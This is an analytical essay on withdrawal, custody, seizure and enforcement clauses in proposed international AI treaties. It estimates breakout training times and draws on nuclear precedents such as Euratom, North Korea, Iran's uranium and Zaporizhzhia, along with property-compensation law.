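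Without Article 83, Euratom could have argued that its title survived, since it had acquired the material before Britain left. The two sides were free to agree otherwise and had little reason to fight over it. Euratom's title had never given it much control, and nobody feared what Britain might do with the plutonium, because Britain already had nuclear weapons. Britain still had to set up its own inspection system, sign a new agreement with the IAEA, and negotiate nuclear trade agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia, because the old arrangements had been made through Euratom.

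An international body that owned chips could lose them in the same way, by giving up its title in exchange for payment. That would be a sensible way to end a commercial arrangement. But if other governments insisted on international ownership because they feared what the host state would do with the chips, they would lose the protection they wanted.

### Duties that stay with the material

An IAEA agreement of the ordinary NPT type lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT. The older type, which covers particular plants or materials, can continue after the state leaves. North Korea signed one in 1977 for two nuclear research facilities. On paper it could have continued after 2003, but no inspectors were left in the country to apply it.

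Suppliers can also reserve a right of return. American law generally requires one in nuclear trade agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons. If the country ends its IAEA safeguards or sets off a nuclear explosive, the United States can demand back the material and equipment it supplied, and any plutonium the country made with them. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged all nuclear exporters to adopt similar terms. It also affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the NPT. A right of return would not have recovered North Korea's plutonium, though, because the country had made it in a reactor it built itself.

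Both ideas would apply more widely to chips, since most countries import nearly all of theirs. A sales contract could require inspection for as long as the chip exists, whether or not the buyer's government stays in the treaty. It could also let the supplier buy the chips back at their current value if that government left. Used chips are much easier to ship than used reactor fuel, which is dangerously radioactive. But a right of return is only a legal claim, and a government that wanted the chips for a forbidden training run would presumably refuse to honour it. Such a right would also do little to restrain the United States or China, which have their own chip companies.

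### The withdrawal clauses in the AI drafts

The AI treaty drafts take their exit clauses from older arms control treaties. Like the NPT, they let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

| Text | Notice | Must the state explain its reasons? | What happens to the chips or material |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Three months, to the other parties and the Security Council | Yes | No clause |
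| Miotti–Wasil treaty | Six months, to the UN Secretary-General | Yes | No clause |
| September draft, If Anyone Builds It | 12 months, to the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) | No | The state sends its chips to control approved by ISIA, or disables them permanently |
| November draft, Scher and colleagues | 12 months, to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) | No | The same, but the American–Chinese Executive Council approves who controls the chips |

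A state that left the Miotti–Wasil treaty would keep all its chips. The treaty leaves the creation of an inspectorate for later, and even if one existed by then, it would normally lose its right of entry when the state's other duties ended. Other governments would get six months' warning. The value of that warning would depend on how much the state could do once free of the rules.

### How fast could a state break out?

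Scher and colleagues assume that H100s reach half their rated 8-bit speed, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second each. The length of a training run is then:

time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵)

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the treaty limit, takes about 12 days on 100,000 chips. The table gives times for other chip counts and run sizes.

| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
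|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 2 months |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 6 days |

These figures cover only computation. They assume that the state already has working code, training data and a power supply, and that a very large cluster is as efficient as a small one, which is optimistic. But a government could prepare much of this during the notice period, while inspectors were still watching its chips. If it kept the example data centre running, it could follow the rules until the notice period ended and pass the treaty limit the next afternoon.

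If a withdrawing state followed North Korea's example and expelled the inspectors on the day it gave notice, the same data centre could complete about 15 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP during a six-month notice period, or 31 during a twelve-month one. A longer notice period would therefore allow more illegal runs, though it would also give other governments more time to negotiate or prepare a response. The notice period slows a breakout only if the chips are switched off or taken out of the country before it ends.

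### What Article XV would take away

The MIRI drafts try to ensure this. Under Article XV of both, a state that gives notice must spend the 12 months helping to certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either send its covered chip clusters, and other equipment that could help create superintelligence, abroad to approved control or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they readily found in earlier treaties. They aim to reduce the need for other states to use force against one that leaves.

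The drafts follow the safeguards model only while a state remains a member. Once it gives notice, companies that have always held and run their own chips must hand them over or destroy them. Sending the chips abroad would amount to custody, because Article XV requires a change of control and doesn't mention title. A company could therefore still own chips moved to a data centre in another country. It might even keep using them, since the drafts allow people in non-member countries to rent monitored chips over a network. Neither draft provides for compensation for chips a company has to destroy, so it would have to seek payment from its own government.

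The state would have to give up nearly all its chips for this to work. If it kept 10,000 of the 100,000 H100s in the example, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. For the run to take a year, the state would have to give up all but about 3,200. Article XV goes further, covering every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

Moving the chips out of one data centre is feasible. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the site's servers would weigh about 1,600 tonnes in total, or roughly 15 loads for a large cargo plane. Finding another site with enough power would take longer, because the data centre uses around 140 megawatts. If the United States withdrew, other countries would need roughly 21 gigawatts of new data centre capacity to run its share of the world's chips, and nobody could build that in a year. Most of those chips would have to be stored or scrapped.

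The rule on factories is even more demanding. Article XV gives equipment for making advanced computer chips as an example of what a withdrawing country must give up, and Article II counts any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology as advanced. That includes processors for phones and many for cars. A country with a large chip industry would lose much of it by leaving, including parts that have little to do with AI. The drafters could limit this loss by naming only the machines needed to make AI chips.

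The certificate also requires inspectors to confirm that the departing state cannot "deploy" systems above the treaty's thresholds, which they could not honestly do. DeepSeek-R1 is freely available and already above those thresholds. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run it, and Article XV would let the state keep clusters of that size. The drafters were presumably thinking of new models, but the text exempts existing models only for members.

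The biggest gap in both drafts is the lack of a timetable within the 12 months. A government could keep every chip running until the eleventh month and then refuse to ship any. A better clause would require the largest sites to switch off within days of the notice, watched by inspectors already on site, and to ship their chips later. A full year switched off would cost the owner of the example data centre about $850 million in lost chip value. A government would hesitate to impose that loss on its own companies just to gain leverage in a negotiation.

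### Who would make the state comply?

If the United States or China gave notice of withdrawal under the November draft, it would remain on the Executive Council for 12 months. The council has to approve who takes control of the chips, so the United States, for example, could block every proposed destination for its chips. It would then have to disable them, but it could veto the CTB's decisions about how. Under the September draft, ISIA's council could outvote a departing power.

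The veto causes a different problem when a smaller state leaves. If Japan withdrew, the United States and China would have to agree on where its chips went, and each would object to a plan that strengthened the other. They might find it easier to agree to destroy the chips.

A state that kept its chips would still be in breach after the 12 months. Under the commission's commentary, a treaty's exit terms take priority over the default rule that withdrawal ends a state's duties, so the duty to remove the chips should outlast membership. To enforce that duty, other states would have to apply trade pressure or use force, which both drafts allow.

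Article XV would work best on states that left for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, such as the cost of inspections or a quarrel over trade secrets. A government that left to build a forbidden system would most want to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective, and point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea. Article XV would still remove some doubt about a withdrawing state's intentions. Under the NPT, a government can leave with its nuclear plants intact and claim that it only wants electricity. Under Article XV, a state still running a large cluster when its notice expired would be in open violation, whatever it said the chips were for.

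This clarity would make the treaty harder to join. A government would have to accept in advance that it could lose its data centres and chip factories if it left, even if its rivals had started to cheat. Article XV has no exception for a state that leaves because others broke the rules. An exception would be fair to honest members, but any state could claim it, so an impartial body would have to judge within the notice period whether others had broken the rules.

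### Limiting the number of chips beforehand

Having fewer chips would also slow a state's breakout. Under Article VI.7 of the November draft, the Executive Council may limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit should allow enough production to replace ageing chips and modestly expand approved uses, but not enough to build up a surplus that would help a state break out after withdrawing. The September draft has no such provision.

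Suppose the council wanted to hold the world's stock at 20 million chips, and each chip lasted four years. Factories could then make five million a year. This would keep breakout times from getting shorter through growth in the stock, but it would not lengthen them, because a state that had 100,000 H100s before the cap would have as many afterwards. To lengthen breakout times, the council would have to cap production below the number of chips that wore out each year.

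The cap applies to the world's output rather than to each country's share, so a single country could still accumulate much of the total. The council would have to use its control over transfers to prevent this, although the draft presumes approval for sales between members. The council should also count H100-equivalents instead of chips, because newer chips are faster. The draft's restrictions on designing better chips would slow the increase in speed, but factories could still switch to the best existing designs.

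Article XV covers more than data centres partly because a departing state could use its factories to replace the chips it gave up. If it gave up all its chips but kept a tenth of the capped production, it could make 500,000 a year. It would have another 100,000 within about ten weeks.

### Placing the chips abroad from the start

Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers that they left out of their draft. Some rely on locks that would let other states shut down the chips remotely. Another is to place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner's government withdrew. For example, a French company's chips might run in Switzerland, and France could not take them with it if it withdrew.

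Hosting a state's chips in another country would solve the timing problem in Article XV, because no chips would need to move during the notice period. It would be much harder to arrange for the United States and China, which have most of the world's chips and would have to trust smaller countries with them. The host would also gain a large data centre on its soil and could itself withdraw from the treaty, so its promise to give up the chips would matter as much as the owner's.

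## Who could seize the chips, and by what right?

A government that hosts a data centre controls the roads, police and power lines around it, no matter who owns the chips inside. On paper, international law protects an agency's own property well, protects goods it holds for others less clearly, and gives an inspector only a right to visit. These differences do little to prevent a seizure, but they determine who can demand the chips back afterwards.

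### Immunity from confiscation

The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes UN premises inviolable, so the host country's police may not enter without permission. It also protects UN property, "wherever located and by whomsoever held", from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation. The IAEA's Board approved a very similar agreement in 1959. If an international body owned the chips in the example data centre, the same wording would protect them even with a private contractor running the site.

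The 1946 convention binds a state only while it belongs to the UN. A chip treaty that copied this rule would remove the protection just when a host left the treaty, so the host agreement should keep the immunity in force until the body has removed its chips. In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 protects the property of designated organisations from confiscation, but the president can withdraw that protection by executive order. A body with chips there would therefore want its immunity written into a treaty.

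If a state took an organisation's property, the organisation could not sue in the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties to a case there. A clause in the 1946 convention instead lets the UN ask the court for an advisory opinion, which both sides must accept as decisive. The first time the UN used it, in a dispute with Malaysia over a UN human rights expert, the court took almost nine months to give its opinion. The example data centre could complete four training runs the size of Grok 4's in that time.

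### Three different wrongs

| What the host state does | Legal wrong | What others can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Takes chips that an international body owns | Confiscates the body's property and breaches its immunity | Return of the chips, or their value |
| Takes chips out of an agency's custody | Breaks the terms of the deposit, and perhaps the immunity of the agency's premises | Return of the chips to custody |
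| Shuts out inspectors | Breaks its promise to admit them | Renewed access |

The law is least clear about custody. The immunity covers property the agency owns, even when someone else holds it, but doesn't clearly cover chips the agency holds for other owners. The inviolability of the agency's premises would help if the chips were kept in its own building, but the 1982 plans for plutonium storage would have put the stores inside national plants. A custody treaty should explicitly extend the immunity to deposited chips. Otherwise a government that seized them could argue that it had only helped one of its companies recover the company's equipment.

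Under safeguards, a host state can take the chips without wronging the agency. If the American government nationalised the example data centre, it would probably have to notify the treaty body of the new owner, but it could comply with either MIRI draft as long as inspectors kept their access. It would then directly command the chips and staff, and the only rules left for it to breach would be the limits on how the chips are used.

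### Zaporizhzhia: title without possession

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, Europe's largest, belongs to Energoatom, a Ukrainian state company. Russian troops captured it on 4 March 2022. That October, President Vladimir Putin decreed that the plant was Russian federal property and ordered his government to set up a new operator. The IAEA's Board and the UN General Assembly both demanded that Russia give the plant up, and the IAEA continued to treat it as Ukrainian. Russia kept the plant, and from February 2024 its operator barred workers who had not signed contracts with it.

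IAEA staff have been stationed at the plant since September 2022. They have reported on shelling, power cuts and safety. Without them, other governments would have had to rely on the two armies for this information. But the staff depend on the occupiers for access and have repeatedly reported that they could not enter parts of the site.

Russia had to invade to take the plant, whereas a host state would already have its police outside the data centre. Ukraine had sovereignty over the land and an army fighting to get it back, but that was not enough to recover the plant. An international body with only legal title and a guard force would have little chance against its host.

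### Recalling what the agency supplied

The IAEA's own power to take material away is narrow. Under Article XII of its Statute, if a state breaks the terms of an IAEA project and doesn't correct this within a reasonable time, the agency can withdraw the material and equipment that it or a member supplied for the project. The Board can also call for the return of these items when it finds that a state has not complied with its obligations. The Statute gives the IAEA no force to collect them, so in practice the agency relies on the state to hand them over.

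The power also doesn't cover what a state has produced for itself, such as the uranium Iran enriched in its own plants. A chip body with a similar clause could recall chips it had supplied, but not those a company had bought before the treaty, which at the start would be nearly all chips.

### What the MIRI drafts authorise

The MIRI drafts go much further. Under Article XI.3(b) of both, the Executive Council can "require relinquishment of AI hardware" if it finds that a country has violated the treaty. This applies to any AI hardware, whoever supplied it.

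The procedure starts when one party raises a concern about another. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself, after which the concerned party can take it to the council. Scher and colleagues based the five-day limit on a ten-day one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and suggest that even five days may be too long. They are probably right, since the example data centre could do about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in five days, or 43 times the limit on a training run.

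Neither draft specifies who would receive the relinquished chips, whether title would pass with them, or whether the country could get them back. An order under Article XI.3(b) could therefore impose custody or international ownership as a punishment, though the treaty otherwise leaves chips with their owners. Like the IAEA's recall, the order depends on the offending country's cooperation. Under the November draft, the United States and China could each veto it.

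Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, intercepting or seizing covered chip clusters, and military strikes to disable or destroy hardware. The target need not have joined the treaty, and the September draft on the If Anyone Builds It website also allows action against a state that has withdrawn.

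Except in emergencies, a state may use force only after trying measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat has ended. The state may not annex territory or change a regime, and it must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

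These limits are sensible, but the attacking state applies most of them itself. It doesn't need the council's approval. The council reviews the action afterwards, and under the November draft the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty could leave the threat of force implicit, as similar agreements often do, but that stating it strengthens deterrence and makes it possible to write down limits.

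Article XII bars actions that are a pretext for "resource extraction", but it has no rule on what a state may do with chips it has captured. If China seized 10,000 chips from a violator and installed them at home, it would remove one danger but add to its own computing capacity. A requirement to destroy captured chips or hand them to the treaty body could close this gap.

### Would this count as self-defence?

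Both drafts base Article XII on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Apart from self-defence, the Charter allows force between states only when the Security Council authorises it. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so Article XII depends on a right to strike first.

Many lawyers accept such a right when an attack is imminent. The usual test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Seizing chips to stop a two-month training run would probably fail this test, because there would be time to deliberate.

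The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, in June 1981. Israel believed the reactor would produce plutonium for bombs and claimed self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published principles on self-defence under which imminence depends partly on whether the defender will have another chance to act. If a superintelligence could destroy humanity soon after being built, the last chance to stop it would come during training or earlier. On that reading, a strike on the data centre might qualify as self-defence even though nobody was about to launch a missile.

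The argument requires good evidence that a particular project would produce superintelligence. Instead of requiring that evidence, the September draft treats any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would then qualify, although DeepSeek-R1 took more compute to train and is in public use. Proportionality should still rule out bombing over a small breach. Parties to the treaty can accept the presumption among themselves, but a court or a government outside the treaty would have no reason to accept it.

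Between members, consent may be a better legal basis than self-defence, but it offers no basis for attacking a country that never joined. A state can lawfully invite foreign forces onto its territory, and a member would have agreed to Article XII by joining. Lawyers dispute whether consent given years ahead still binds a government that has changed its mind, because states cannot contract out of the ban on aggressive force. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

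Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for Article XII, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iran in June 2025, and the disarmament of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The two Iranian cases show that states sometimes use force against another country's nuclear programme, which is weak evidence that they have the right to. Iraq is the better precedent because the Security Council ordered it to give up its bomb-usable material as a condition of the ceasefire. By February 1994 the IAEA had taken all the known material out of the country, which it could do because Iraq had lost a war and accepted the terms.

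### Iran's uranium: bombed but not taken

Iran's enriched uranium shows how much harder it is to take material from a government that has not accepted such terms. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged its three known working enrichment plants. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from weapons grade, when the bombing began. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, so this is enough for about ten bombs.

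Inspectors had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites until the strikes, after which Iran kept them away from the bombed ones. A year later the IAEA had no information on the uranium stockpile and was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to a confidential agency report described in the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). In RFE/RL's *The IAEA Faces a New Nuclear Puzzle Inside Iran* (2026), the former IAEA negotiator Laura Rockwood said returning inspectors' key task would be to locate the uranium.

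A second war began in early 2026, and the United States considered sending troops to seize Iran's uranium. Much of it was deep in tunnels, mainly at Isfahan, Natanz and Fordow, according to a CNN report summarised in Ynet's *US prepared urgent ground mission to seize Iran's uranium* (2026). The military prepared a ground operation in May, but President Trump blocked it because he feared heavy American casualties, Iranian retaliation and damage to the world economy. Trump said that troops would probably have needed up to two weeks and specialist equipment (Al Bawaba's *Two Weeks on the Ground* (2026)). In July, the United States was again considering a mission, which the New York Post reported could require thousands of troops, special forces and bomb-disposal teams, according to Ynet's *US mulls sending special forces into Iran* (2026).

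Negotiators came closer to obtaining the uranium than the soldiers did. In June an American official described an understanding under which the United States would receive it. According to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026), the two governments reached an interim deal and the head of the IAEA expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Iran insisted that they could come only after a final agreement. By mid-November, Iranian officials were rejecting proposals to send the uranium abroad and Trump was insisting he didn't need a deal, International Business Times reported in *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026). Inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). On 19 November,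 Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were demanding that Iran restore inspectors' access.

After 17 months and two military campaigns, nobody outside Iran could verify where the uranium was. The strikes deprived Iran of the plants it was known to be using, but force worked much better against the machines than against the uranium. Other governments also lost the inspections they had relied on to know how much uranium there was.

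A data centre would be harder to carry away than an enrichment programme but easier to stop. The uranium weighs less than half a tonne, while the servers in the example data centre weigh about 1,600 tonnes. But the chips are useless without a large power supply, so an attacker could stop a training run by cutting the power. Enriched uranium stays dangerous after the plant loses power, and in this respect it is more like a finished model than a chip.

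A government that expected a strike could also move some chips beforehand. A tenth of the example centre's servers would weigh about 160 tonnes, or about eight lorry loads. If the government found about 14 megawatts of power elsewhere, it could use those 10,000 chips for a large training run. Inspectors with a register of serial numbers might notice they were gone, but after a bombing it would be hard to tell which missing chips had been moved and which were under the rubble.

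### Paying the private owners

A government that takes chips from companies to carry out a treaty must follow its own property law. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the clause covers movable goods as well as land. The president would probably also need a law from Congress. In 1952, the Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

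The bill depends heavily on which of the four rights the government takes.

| Measure | American precedent | Likely result for chip owners |
|---|---|---|
| Takes title | *Horne* (2015): the government had to pay for the raisins it took from growers | Market value of the chips |
| Takes possession for some years | *Kimball Laundry* (1949): the Army ran a private laundry during the Second World War | Rent, and perhaps payment for lost customers |
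| Orders the owner to stop using them | *Central Eureka Mining* (1958): a wartime order closed gold mines | Possibly nothing |

The owners in *Central Eureka* got no compensation because the government had only ordered them to stop work, and had not occupied or used the mines. A court might treat the power-off rule in the MIRI drafts the same way. If so, a government could make $3.4 billion of chips worthless without compensating their owners, but would have to pay for the chips if it handed them to an international body that kept them running for hospitals. This gives finance ministries a reason to prefer the safeguards model. The precedent might not apply, though, because the government closed the gold mines to free up labour and equipment during a war, whereas a chip treaty might last for decades.

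Even where the government must pay, the parties could disagree about the price. Chips that nobody may use for large training runs will sell for less than before the treaty. American courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the government's own project, but a government could argue that the training ban was a separate measure. Lenders could have a claim too. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the government took over some unfinished boats, and the Supreme Court held that it had to compensate suppliers who lost their liens on the boats as a result.

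Other countries have similar rules, but the required payment varies. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government that takes property must normally pay a sum reasonably related to its value, which can be less than the full market price. China's constitution provides for compensation when the state expropriates private property. Foreign owners may be able to bring a claim under an investment treaty, so a country that seized an American company's data centre could face international arbitration as well as diplomatic protests.

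An owner that had broken the law would have a weaker claim to compensation, since governments can often confiscate the tools of a crime without paying. Article XII of the MIRI drafts has no compensation clause, so if another country bombed the example data centre because of one tenant's forbidden training run, the owner, its lenders and its other tenants would have no claim under the treaty.

### What a captor needs besides the chips

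Russia's experience at Zaporizhzhia shows that capturing a nuclear plant is easier than using it. The plant's reactors stopped supplying the grid in September 2022 and had not resumed by the end of 2025. Fighting repeatedly cut the plant's outside power lines, the collapse of the Kakhovka dam in 2023 drained its main cooling reservoir, and by early 2024 fewer than half of its pre-war workers remained.

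A captured data centre would likewise need power, cooling and engineers who know the system. The example centre uses about 140 megawatts, and if its cooling failed at full load, the chips would have to shut down within minutes to avoid damage. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, most of them from hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Automatic tools can restart the run, but someone has to replace the broken parts.

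The captor would also need passwords, the chips' driver software, training code and data. Some of this might still be on the site's disks, along with a tenant's partly trained model. Encrypting the disks would then deny the captor material worth more than the chips alone. If the chips had a remote lock, the captor would need licences as well.

A host government could obtain most of this quickly. It controls the grid, and it can order or pay local engineers to stay. This would be easiest under safeguards, because the company's staff already run the site. Under custody or ownership, the government would have to replace any foreign engineers who left, which could take weeks or months if the agency had never let local staff run the whole system. An agency worried about its host therefore has a security reason to staff key positions with foreigners, although this would make the host resent it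 more.

Foreign forces would have almost none of these advantages, so they would do better to disable the site. They could cut the power lines, destroy the cooling equipment or hit the large transformers, which can take two years or more to replace. This would also endanger fewer people than attacking the building.

Concentrating the chips makes both kinds of seizure easier. An attacker could disable 100,000 chips by hitting one substation, but a rebellious general or a host government could capture them by surrounding one site. The 1946 plan dealt with this by spreading plants among nations, and drafters could also spread chips within a country. If the same chips were split among ten sites with slow links between them, each site would need four months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 12 days if all the chips were at one site. A host government could still seize all ten sites and bring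 the servers together, but other states would probably see the lorries and the new power lines.

Satellites could still find sites of that size, but the inspectorate would have far more of them to cover. At 10,000 chips a site, the 20 million chips shipped by late 2025 would fill 2,000 sites. The IAEA covers fewer sites than that with occasional visits, while the MIRI drafts call for continuous inspection.
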